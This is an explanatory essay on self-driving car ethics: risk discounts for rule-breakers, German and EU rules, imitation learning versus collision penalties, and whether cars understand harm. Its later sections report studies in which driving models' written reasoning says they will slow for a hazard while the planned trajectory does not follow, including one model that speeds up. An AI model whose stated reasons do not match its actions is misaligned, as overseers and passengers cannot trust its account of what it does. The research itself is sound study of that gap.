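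The planner developed by Geisslinger and colleagues can give less weight to the risk faced by a person who breaks a traffic rule. It gives each road user a responsibility score between 0 and 1 and reduces their risk by that share when averaging. To assign responsibility, it maps the area each person could reach without breaking a rule and treats them as at least partly responsible for any predicted collision outside it. Drivers also get a small score just for being in a heavy vehicle, which favours pedestrians.

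Suppose the cyclist next to the lorry is riding where cycling is forbidden. If the planner used only the average, the car would stop giving the cyclist extra room once r passed 0.4. With the survey weights, it would stop at about 0.7, because the equality term doesn't include the discount. With equal weights, it would give the extra room whatever the value of r.

In the 2022 version, J_B and J_R taken together can also improve as a rule-breaker's risk goes up, because J_B is an average over all road users but J_R is a plain sum. With two people involved, this happens when r is above 0.5, since it then outweighs the rule-breaker's whole share of the average. With ten people, it happens when r is above 0.1. Geisslinger recognises in the thesis that a car could end up trying to endanger the person responsible, and divides J_R by the number of road users to prevent it.

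The main argument for the discount is fairness to everyone else. If a car must endanger either a man who ran a red light or a woman waiting on the pavement, most people would say the man should bear the risk. Participants in the Moral Machine also tended to save people who were crossing legally. Geisslinger and colleagues add that without some discount, pedestrians might learn to step out in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop.

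That second argument is weak. People who step out expect the car to brake, and a slightly lower weight in a formula they have never heard of won't deter them. Those least able to follow the rules, such as small children, are also the least likely to respond to incentives.

A car also can't tell why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a careless pedestrian and one who is running for their life. A cyclist who swerves out of a lane may be avoiding a car door that the self-driving car can't see. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was crossing where she wasn't supposed to. Under this scheme, that could have lowered the weight given to her safety in a planner that was already failing to predict her path.

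The discount has a further problem that the fairness argument doesn't address. The planner weighs the discounted risk against travel time and comfort as well as against other people's safety, so it becomes more likely to endanger a rule-breaker just to save its passengers time. Even if a jaywalker should bear a risk that would otherwise fall on a bystander, that doesn't justify endangering the jaywalker to save four seconds. If engineers want a discount at all, it should apply only when somebody else's safety is at stake, and never to a person who might be a child.

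### What German and European rules require

The code published by Germany's ethics commission on automated driving in 2017 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, in an unavoidable crash. It puts people before animals and property. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the code, those who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

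The code does accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. This can look contradictory, because reducing the number of victims seems to involve setting some people off against others. Geisslinger gives the usual answer, that nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. A rule that lowers everyone's risk beforehand treats no particular person as a means of saving others.

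Geisslinger says this works if the programming lowers each person's risk to the same extent, and thinks the planner meets that test, but this is doubtful. The planner lowered harm for all three groups compared with the standard planner, but by 23% for its own passengers and 81% for pedestrians and cyclists. It made its passengers slightly worse off than the selfish planner did. A better defence of the planner is that pedestrians and cyclists started with far more of the risk.

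Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving turned part of the code into binding requirements. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. So a carmaker in Germany may not build in the third-strongest preference found in the Moral Machine experiment, for saving the young over the old.

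The European expert group's 20 recommendations of 2020 aren't binding, but they go further on everyday risk. The group wants carmakers to reduce the inequality between vulnerable road users and everyone else, and to handle dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also includes the ban on weighing personal characteristics, and it forbids putting the protection of people inside the car ahead of the protection of people outside it. That requirement would be hard to meet with a planner that considers only its occupants' interests.

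Age affects how likely a person is to run into the road and how badly a collision would hurt them, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave it out of their harm estimates altogether. The German code and the German law ban distinctions by age for crashes in which the car can't avoid endangering somebody. They don't prevent a car from slowing down outside a school because children are likely to run out, since the car isn't choosing between victims.

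## Can a car learn restraint from human drivers instead of written limits?

A car can learn a lot of everyday restraint, such as stopping at red lights, by copying human drivers, without anyone writing a rule or penalty for it. It learns much less about emergencies because recordings of human driving contain so few. In tests published in November 2026, learned driving software often planned to drive straight through a pedestrian who appeared in front of the car. Most of the fixes explicitly build collision avoidance back into the software.

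### Copying a driver who slows down

Imitation learning has an objective too, but it measures only how closely a network matches recorded drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the standard objective, an average over N recorded moments:

loss = (1/N) × sum of mismatches between the network's action and the driver's

The formula contains no term for pedestrians, harm or travel time. Suppose ten drivers pass the row of parked cars from the earlier example, nine at 30 km/h and one at 50. If the mismatch is the squared difference in speed, the network minimises it by outputting the average, 32 km/h. It slows down because the drivers did, and nobody has to decide how much travel time avoiding a collision is worth.

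An experiment at Waymo suggests that a car can learn some traffic rules from human drivers. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained software on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, combining imitation with a simple reward based only on the distance to other vehicles and to the edge of the road. The team examined 40 failures and found only one crash caused by running a red light, so the software had apparently learned from the drivers to stop at red lights. The count leaves out red lights that it ran without crashing.

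The same formula also copies bad habits. If nine of the ten drivers pass the parked cars at 50 km/h, the average is 48 km/h, and matching the drivers more closely doesn't make the car safer. Five human drivers passed the stopped school bus in Austin, and a network trained on drivers like them could learn to do the same.

### Why the recordings contain so few warnings

In the parked-cars example, a driver travelling at 50 km/h hits someone once in 10,000 passes. Recordings of the other 9,999 passes show fast driving in which nobody is hit.

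Real recordings contain even fewer collisions. Waymo estimates one pedestrian injury per 2.9 million miles of human driving. At that rate, 100,000 miles of driving would contain 0.03 such crashes on average, so probably none.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that even recordings of dangerous moments almost always end safely, because drivers usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash. The researchers tested two world models, which generate video of what might happen next, on dashcam footage from just before real crashes. The models often generated a future without a crash. A planner that relied on such a model could rate a dangerous trajectory as highly as a cautious one.

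### How small errors grow

A network can also steer the car into positions where no recorded driver has been, a problem engineers call distribution shift. If the car starts passing the parked cars with a metre to spare but its heading is off by one degree towards them, it will be 87 centimetres closer after 50 metres. Careful drivers don't get that close, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover, and the network's next action may be worse.

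*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares two versions of software that predicts trajectories, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on its own earlier outputs. The two versions did about equally well when they predicted a whole trajectory at once. When they had to keep updating it, so that errors could build up, the version trained on its own outputs had 17% to 35% fewer collisions.

A network can also learn to brake for the wrong reason. In recordings, a car that is already braking usually keeps braking, so a network can match the driver by copying its own current motion and ignoring the pedestrian. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that scored nearly 10 percentage points lower in simulated driving when it received extra information about its own car's motion.

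Matching humans more closely doesn't guarantee safer driving. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, found that one version given longer imitation training followed human paths most closely in its group but added the most at-fault failures. In 31 of 35 at-fault frontal collisions, the final version was ahead of where the human driver had been, by a median of 2 seconds. Separate rules about pace may have contributed, so imitation isn't necessarily the cause.

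### When a pedestrian suddenly appears

The clearest test of learned restraint is to edit a pedestrian into a real camera image and compare the software's plans with and without the pedestrian. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *ReactBench-AD* on six models built on large networks pretrained on images, text or video. They placed the pedestrian where the car would arrive within two seconds. The table shows how much the share of safe plans rose when the pedestrian was visible to the software two seconds ahead.

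| Model | Standing pedestrian | Crossing pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 (Nvidia) | +35.7 points | +35.1 points |
| Alpamayo 2 (Nvidia) | +15.9 | +34.1 |
| DriveWAM | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| AutoVLA | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| SimWAM | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were unsafe. The last four models barely slowed before impact. Excluding the cases where even hard braking couldn't have prevented a collision hardly changed the results.

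The Nvidia models also write out their reasoning before they plan. The reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian, but the models mostly failed to act on it. This suggests that they hadn't learned how to respond, and that detection wasn't their main problem.

These figures may overstate how often a car would crash, because the test evaluates a single four-second plan and a real car would replan many times in that time. They also don't isolate the effect of imitation, since AutoVLA's training, for example, includes a reinforcement learning stage. But Theodoridis and colleagues easily narrowed the gap with a short period of extra training on edited scenes. It taught ReCogDrive to brake hard, including for objects that hadn't appeared in training, and barely affected its ordinary driving.

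### Showing the car what to do

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let the software drive and replan. They rebuilt real streets in a simulator, added a parked vehicle, and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it. The expert was a simple program that slowed to 4 metres a second before reaching the parked vehicle and, if a pedestrian appeared, braked to stop a metre short.

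The team first trained the software to copy the expert from positions along the expert's route. The team then let the software drive and had the expert supply a correct plan for each position the software reached. The second method, a version of DAgger, addresses distribution shift directly.

| Share of 163 scenarios with a pedestrian collision | ReCogDrive | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 43.6% | 35.6% |
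| After copying the expert on the expert's route | 9.8% | 74.9% |
| After corrections on its own route | 4.9% | 12.3% |

A test without replanning can be misleading. After the first stage, AutoVLA's individual plans avoided the pedestrian more than twice as often as before, but it hit twice as many pedestrians when it had to drive.

Both models learned to slow down before the parked vehicle, but their braking once the pedestrian appeared improved only a little. Slowing early greatly reduces how hard the car must brake later. If a pedestrian appears 6.4 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to react, a car travelling at 4 metres a second can stop a metre short by braking at about 2.4 m/s². At 8 metres a second, it would need about 23 m/s² to stop at the same point, more than twice what a car can manage on a dry road.

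Each scenario also had a counterpart in which nobody stepped out. Without these counterparts in its training, ReCogDrive's plans avoided the pedestrian 94% of the time instead of 75%, but mainly because it braked everywhere. On an empty street, its plans covered only 22% of the distance the expert's did. A car can therefore achieve a low collision rate merely by learning to drive very slowly.

On a test track with a dummy pedestrian, ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five runs before the training and four of five after the first stage. The version with corrections on its own route, which did best in simulation, passed safely in only two. With so few runs, chance could explain much of this. The untrained and first-stage versions had five safe runs between them, and if the training had made no difference, the first-stage version would still get at least four of those about a tenth of the time.

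None of this training used a reward or a collision penalty. But the car learned from an expert that followed rules people had written for slowing and stopping, and Luo and colleagues chose which version of the software to keep by how rarely it hit the pedestrian.

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, also train their software on corrections from positions it reaches while driving. Two of the researchers work only for CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. In a benchmark of unfamiliar situations, the software completed 63% of routes successfully, compared with 55% for the system they started from.

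### Adding a reward for not crashing

The imitation formula penalises a path 30 centimetres from the driver's by the same amount whether that space is empty or has a person in it. Lu and colleagues describe software trained by imitation that hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while their version with a reward left enough room. They think imitation is insensitive to small collisions because it has no explicit penalty for them.

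The penalty starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and grows as the gap shrinks. As written in the paper, the formula doesn't include distance to pedestrians, although the failure count includes collisions with any object. On the hardest 1% of test scenes, plain imitation crashed or left the road in 5.8% of cases, a stronger form of imitation trained in simulation did so in 4.2%, and imitation with the reward did so in 2.6%. Across all the test scenes, imitation with the reward covered about 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 98% for plain imitation, so some of the added safety may have come from driving less far.

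Canevaro and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, give a cleaner comparison because they trained the same network in four ways. They tested it on a simulated motorway and in nuPlan, a simulator in which the other traffic reacts to the car.

| Training method | Motorway runs that ended early | nuPlan score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.7% | 32 |
| Practice in simulation, with a reward inferred from drivers | 9.3% | 59 |
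| Imitation plus a safety reward | 20.0% | 78 |
| Practice in simulation, with a reward for staying near the human's path | 7.3% | 87 |

Runs end early for reasons such as a collision, and the motorway figures for imitation alone and imitation plus a safety reward varied a lot between repeats. Still, the second row shows that practice can help a lot even when the reward comes from human behaviour. The most successful method also relies mainly on human examples, but a collision ends the run and brings a fixed penalty. The researchers present this rule as a limit on where the human path is a useful guide, not as a preference about driving, but it still trains the software to avoid collisions.

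Training with rewards brings back the earlier problem of undervalued collisions. It also takes a lot of computation when a simulator has to render every camera image. *OPTED* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of reinforcement learning at the scale needed for better-than-human driving.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Instead of setting a penalty, engineers can ask people which of two drives they prefer and infer a reward from the answers. Take the two speeds on the street of parked cars, and let w be an unknown penalty, in seconds, for a collision risk of one in 10,000:

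- reward at 30 km/h = −12.0
- reward at 50 km/h = −7.2 − w

A standard formula turns the rewards into a prediction of what people will choose:

probability of preferring 30 = 1 / (1 + e^(reward at 50 − reward at 30))

If w starts at zero, the exponent is 4.8 and the formula predicts that fewer than 1% of people will prefer the slower drive. If 90% actually prefer it, training raises w to about 7.0, where the prediction matches. The learned reward is then −12.0 for the slow drive and −14.2 for the fast one, so the car drives at 30.

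Nobody had to choose the penalty, but its accuracy depends on the judgement of the people whose preferences set it. A w of 7.0 treats one collision as equal to 70,000 seconds of travel time, while the official American figures imply at least 39 million. If only 10% of people preferred the slower drive, w would settle at about 2.6 and the car would drive at 50. That could easily happen, because someone comparing two video clips would see a slow drive and a fast one, with no crash in either.

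*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets its preferences from 11,162 times that drivers in China took over from the software. Drivers sometimes take over too late or for no good reason, so copying what they did next can teach the car to react late. The researchers instead treat the six seconds before a takeover as driving that should score worse than the alternatives. They create some of these alternatives by moving the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier. A second network learns to score them all, and the best ones replace some of the original training examples.

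The original software succeeded in 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from real takeovers. Success required avoiding other road users, obstacles and kerbs. Copying the drivers raised the success rate to 75.3%, and the learned scores raised it to 81.6%. In one scene, the original software braked at 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained version braked earlier and harder, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

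This is the best evidence here that a car can learn more restraint without a written collision penalty. But a takeover isn't always a judgement about harm. Only 22% of these takeovers concerned avoiding obstacles, while 36% concerned navigation. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes DriveDPO, which also learns from comparisons but uses written safety scores to reject trajectories that look human and are unsafe.

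### A check that can overrule the network

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and check its output. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a filter that passes on safe actions and changes unsafe ones. The filter uses the kind of limit described earlier, which lets the car approach an obstacle only as fast as its remaining margin allows. In 30-second simulated runs, an undertrained network caused an average of 7 to 29 collisions without the filter, depending on the traffic scenario, and none with it.

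That network was trained by reinforcement learning, but a filter can work the same way on a network trained by imitation. The result is less reassuring about pedestrians, because the filter was designed to keep the car away from the edges of the road, which don't move. A filter for avoiding pedestrians would also depend on the software detecting them, and detection was part of the problem in Tempe.

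Learned driving and a simple collision check can make up for each other's weaknesses. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the software learned to slow down before it could see anyone but remained poor at emergency braking. A simple collision check can brake as hard as the car allows, but it would not slow the car for a parked van until somebody appeared.

### What the companies combine

Waymo combines learning from human drivers with written limits. Its networks produce a list of objects as well as a trajectory, which gives its separate validation layer something to check. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based, so it isn't purely a set of written rules.

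Waymo also relies less on human examples than it used to. In 2025, it wrote that its driverless mileage far exceeded its recordings of human driving. When its Critic program flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation. Waymo's low injury rate is therefore evidence for this combination of methods, not for imitation alone.

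Nvidia adds reinforcement learning after imitation learning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes focusing this stage on examples where the network's preferences conflict with an explicit reward, mixed with randomly chosen examples. The later Alpamayo models reacted weakly, which suggests that such a stage doesn't guarantee good emergency braking. A finished car might behave differently because a manufacturer could add its own checks.

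Tesla relies more on a single network, trained partly by reinforcement learning. An outsider who doesn't know the reward can't tell how much of the software's caution was learned from human drivers and how much comes from a penalty in that reward. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", which is a reason to have an independent check, however the model was trained.

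The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi also trains its software further in simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a substantially lower collision rate after reinforcement learning in generated scenes.

### Which restraint still has to be imposed?

In ordinary driving, a car can learn restraint without an explicit rule against harm. Software has learned to stop at red lights from examples of people doing so, and it can learn to slow beside parked vehicles if its examples show drivers slowing there.

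The claim holds up much better in practice for sudden danger. Engineers still supply most of that restraint through staged emergencies, collision penalties and checks that can reject a trajectory. The work with driver takeovers suggests that human corrections could replace some of this, and a company with a large fleet could collect many more recordings of hard braking. But someone would still have to filter out the late reactions and lucky escapes, or the car would learn from those too.

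## Can a car recognise that harming a pedestrian is wrong?

A self-driving car can recognise a pedestrian and treat hitting one as something to avoid, but nobody has shown that any car understands that hitting a pedestrian is wrong, or why. Some driving software now generates written reasons for its manoeuvres, but in tests published in 2026 those reasons often had little influence on the planned path.

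### Detecting, avoiding and understanding

The word "recognise" can refer to three different abilities.

Detection means picking out a person from everything else on the road. Uber's software failed at this in Tempe, where it never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Avoidance means that the software represents injury in some form and ranks a trajectory lower because of it. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does this with a harm score for each person involved, and a rulebook does it by ranking its rule against harm above the others. It is harder to tell whether a network trained by imitation learning does this. Such a network might slow down beside parked vans because the drivers it learned from did, without representing anybody's injury.

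Understanding the moral implications of injuring someone means grasping that it is wrong, and why. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as judgements about what is right or good, in a sense that doesn't reduce to anything else. A car's harm score measures something else, such as a sudden change in speed. If an engineer relabelled it "repair cost" and kept the numbers, the car would drive exactly the same way.

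To help distinguish avoiding harm from understanding that it is wrong, a tester can set the weight on harm to zero and check whether anything else in the system counts against hitting someone.

At the pedestrian crossing in the first section, the penalty was 6.0 for holding speed and 5.5 for easing off, so the car eased off. With a harm weight of zero, the penalties become 4.0 and 5.4, and the car holds its speed. It still detects the man at the kerb and calculates a 5% chance of hitting him, but the calculation no longer affects what it does. A human driver told to ignore pedestrians' injuries would have many reasons to refuse.

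Some cars have a second safeguard. Waymo's separate checking system, for example, could still reject a dangerous trajectory if the main software stopped accounting for collisions. But engineers could also remove the limits this system enforces.

The test is somewhat unfair, because changing a weight is more like brain surgery than giving an order. If a surgeon could remove a driver's concern for other people, the driver might not object afterwards either. But the driver's concern was connected to memories of being hurt, beliefs about what people owe each other, and much else. In a planner, the equivalent is a number, and nothing else in the software would give anyone a reason to restore it. The planners described so far can detect people and avoid injuring them, but they don't understand why they should.

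### Kinds of moral machine

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006, and restated them with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). He doesn't classify driving software, but his scheme fits it fairly easily.

| Kind of agent | What it requires | Moor's example | Nearest case on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact | Its actions help or harm people | A watch that helps its owner to be on time | A car that minimises only travel time |
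| Implicit | Its design includes safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | A car with a collision penalty |
| Explicit | It applies ethical principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots | Arguably, a planner that divides risk fairly |
| Full | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None |

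Moor thinks an explicit agent can act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is a borderline case between an implicit and an explicit agent. It weighs several ethical principles against one another in any traffic scene, but it can't reconsider them or notice that one doesn't fit. Moor accepts that the difference between the two kinds of agent may sometimes be a matter of degree.

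Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, replies that the weaker kinds of agent are not agents at all. That seems right about a watch, which doesn't choose anything, but less obviously right about a car that compares thousands of trajectories.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use a scale instead. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach places technologies along two dimensions, autonomy (what a machine has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what information it can use to decide). A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it senses temperature and can turn on a furnace.

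At the lowest level, operational morality, designers settle the moral questions in advance. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* treats this as an extension of ordinary safety engineering. At the next level, functional morality, the machine can assess a moral problem and respond to it, and the highest level is full moral agency. In *Moral machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen called the autonomous systems of the time "ethically blind" because their decisions involved no explicit moral reasoning.

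The two dimensions are useful because they can vary independently. A car that minimises travel time has as much autonomy as a careful one but almost no ethical sensitivity. Adding information is not enough to give a car understanding, although the scale can make it seem so. A planner with perfect information about a pedestrian's likely injuries would still fail the zero-weight test.

### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

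Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot make moral decisions the way people can. They were writing about autonomous weapons but also discussed driverless cars.

Their first argument is that a machine would need moral judgement written out as a list of rules, and that no such list can capture it. However carefully someone writes the rules, following them will sometimes be plainly wrong. A mild example is a car that waits for ever behind a broken-down van because its rules forbid crossing a solid line.

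The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that a machine needs a list. Networks can learn from examples, as the previous section showed. In a published exchange with Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher known for doubting that morality consists of general principles, suggested that networks might learn from cases much as children do.

The second argument is meant to apply even if a machine someday chooses as well as a person. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises it as the claim that using autonomous weapons would still be wrong because they can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a soldier who joins a just war out of racial hatred. Even if the soldier kills only legitimate targets, most people would find something wrong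 with sending that soldier to fight.

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Constantine Sandis distinguishes considerations that someone acts on from facts that only explain what happened, and asks whether robots can act on considerations. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but they didn't act on it as a consideration. They do act on it if they see a doctor because they keep oversleeping. A high risk score explains why a car brakes and, unlike oversleeping in the case of the missed lecture, also enters into the choice. But the car doesn't take the score to be about a person who matters, so it seems wrong to say that it brakes for the pedestrian's sake.

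Even so, the comparison with the hateful soldier is shaky, because the soldier has a bad reason and the car has no reason of its own. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for the right one. Simpson also thinks Purves and colleagues' argument is unsound.

The argument is even weaker for cars. A pedestrian would sensibly prefer a car that reliably stops, without having reasons of its own, to a kind driver who is looking at a phone. Purves and colleagues accept that other benefits, such as a machine making far fewer mistakes than people do, can outweigh their objection.

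### Is behaving well enough?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, having all the right dispositions would be enough for a car to recognise that harming people is wrong. Moor argues along these lines that a chess program plays chess even though it isn't conscious, and that what matters is whether it gets the right information and processes it well.

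Dancy asks even less of a machine. It should pick the option a wise person would, but it needn't have the concept of appropriateness or feel regret about what it had to give up. Dancy thinks this is already hard, because a slight change in a situation can change what is right. One of Dancy's examples is negligence. No general criteria determine whether someone was negligent, but people who have the concept can tell case by case, which is why courts leave the question to juries.

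The chess comparison is weaker than it seems. The rules of chess define winning, so a program can have the right goal without anyone interpreting it, but nothing comparable defines good treatment of a pedestrian.

The functionalist's standard is also demanding. People who know that hurting others is wrong brake for them, but they also check on someone they have knocked down, refuse requests to drive dangerously, and notice new ways in which they might do harm. The Cruise car that hit a woman in San Francisco pulled over with her trapped underneath. Functionalism therefore leaves open whether a future car could recognise wrongdoing, but gives little support to the idea that present cars do.

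Others think the question is misplaced. AI4Europe's *Ethics for Machines?* (2021) presents machine ethics as a confusion about what machines are. *Why machines cannot be moral* argues that engineers could at best build a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". On a view like Roff's, described earlier, the people who design the car have the obligation not to hurt pedestrians.

Learned software makes that view harder to apply, because engineers don't choose each thing a network does. Nobody at Waymo decided that its cars should drive past stopped school buses. But the company chose to release the software and could test and recall it, so it makes sense to hold the company responsible. Knowing who has the duty doesn't settle how much the software has to understand for the engineers to fulfil it.

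### What do language models answer?

Language models, the software behind chatbots, make the answer less clear because they can explain at length why it is wrong to run someone over to save time. Researchers have mostly asked them the harder question of whom to save.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers gave a language model hypothetical dilemmas in which a car could either protect its passengers or minimise total casualties. They varied whether the model should imagine itself or other people as the passengers, and whether family members or coworkers were involved. The model answered in numbers, which made the results easy to compare.

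Other studies measure models against the Moral Machine survey. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models matched human preferences more closely. The improvement followed a power law, so each doubling in size reduced the mismatch by about the same percentage.

A closer match with the survey respondents' answers doesn't necessarily mean better moral understanding, since a larger model may just be better at predicting what people say. A close match also isn't always desirable, since German law forbids a car to act on the respondents' preference for saving the young.

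The answers are also easy to shift. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told language models to answer as people of different social backgrounds. The models' decisions varied substantially with the persona and, in critical tasks, shifted more than humans' did. Political identity had the most influence on the direction and size of the shift. A car's decision about a pedestrian shouldn't depend on a line of text assigning it a persona, even though people with different politics also disagree.

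These dilemmas also don't test whether a model recognises that hurting people is wrong. A model could give inconsistent answers about whom to save and still consistently answer that hurting anyone is bad. A language model told to ignore pedestrians may well refuse, but this protects them only if the refusal affects the steering and brakes. A planner does not refuse when an engineer changes its weights.

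### Do a car's stated reasons steer it?

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. Such a model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then plan a trajectory that slows the car. The text may give the actual reason for the plan, or the model may have produced the two separately from the same images.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by letting a model write its reasoning about a scene, changing that reasoning, and having the model plan again from the same images. In one example, they replaced "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

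Any change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of that movement, calculated from their results.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 1% | 10% |
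| ORION | 7% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 18% | 19% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to the text's meaning. Negating its decision moved its planned path by an average of 0.6 metres, and by about 2 metres at the end. But deleting all its reasoning had almost no effect, which suggests that the model usually plans much the same path without the reasoning.

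A weak response to edited text isn't always a fault. If the text is changed to "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should rely on the cameras. But then the text doesn't protect the pedestrian, and a passenger who reads it may learn little about why the car slowed down.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their planned trajectories. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side given in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. The two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. Part of the difference may come from the kind of manoeuvre. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right, and this measure would count that as a contradiction.

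In a third test, the researchers edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning consistently left out the object, so the text did depend on the scene. The planned path didn't always change to match the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated action changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its planned path stayed about the same.

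### Can training bring words and driving together?

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning can improve a model's driving without reflecting how the model reached its decision. When they compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 scenes, the version with extra reinforcement learning often planned better trajectories even where its written reasoning was no better or was worse.

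They then trained a second network to check five links in a model's output, including whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and the trajectory fits the justification. They used the results as part of the reward for a driving model.

On about 20,000 German scenes, all five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model trained only to match human trajectories and 28% before either kind of training. The more consistent model's trajectories were about 4% further from the human ones. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, judged whether each link held, though it had agreed with most human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases on each link.

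Consistency between a model's stated reasoning and its driving doesn't prove that the reasoning causes the driving. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could choose its trajectory in some other way and write a justification that matches it perfectly.

Their last test used 66 street scenes with an added sudden hazard, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. The new model both identified the hazard in words and responded because of it in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so chance could easily explain the difference. The low scores matter more than the difference, although they may partly reflect the fact that none of the models had trained on AI-generated images. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on trajectories wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

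These results fit the earlier finding that Nvidia's models usually mentioned a pedestrian who appeared in front of the car but mostly failed to respond. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a practical reason for this gap. Long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so some designs produce the text and the trajectory in parallel from the same visual information. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits on a car's behaviour still come mainly from rule-based software outside these models.

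This is a problem for Moor's view that the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence would be the justifications it gave for its decisions, because those justifications are evidence only if they are connected to the decisions. For now, it is safer to judge a driving model by changing the scene and watching what the car does.

### Responding to human reasons without understanding them

The proposal for meaningful human control doesn't require the car to understand anything. Suryana and colleagues describe it as having two conditions. The first, "tracking", is that the car's behaviour responds to the reasons of the people concerned, including those outside the car. The second, "tracing", is that responsibility can be assigned to suitably informed people.

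Their framework tries to measure tracking. The cyclist scenario described earlier comes from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind, while a human driver overtook illegally. They give the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist one formula each, which scores every moment of a trajectory between 0 and 1. The driver's score stays at 1 until the driver's patience runs out, then falls with each second t spent behind the cyclist:

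driver's score = e^(−0.2t)

The score falls to 0.37 after five more seconds and to 0.14 after ten. The cyclist's score falls similarly if the car stays too close for too long. Staying behind displeases two of the three people, so it came last when all three counted equally.

The total score is a weighted sum of the three, multiplied by a balance factor:

balance = (1 − spread of the weights) × (smallest weight / equal share)

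The spread measures how far the weights are from equal. The balance is 1 when the weights are equal. With weights of 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for each of the others, the formula as printed gives about 0.40, although Suryana and colleagues report 0.487.

If an engineer sets the cyclist's weight to zero, the balance becomes zero, and so does the score of every trajectory, so the system can no longer identify the best one. Of the planners and scoring methods described here, this one comes closest to passing the zero-weight test, because leaving somebody out disables the whole calculation.

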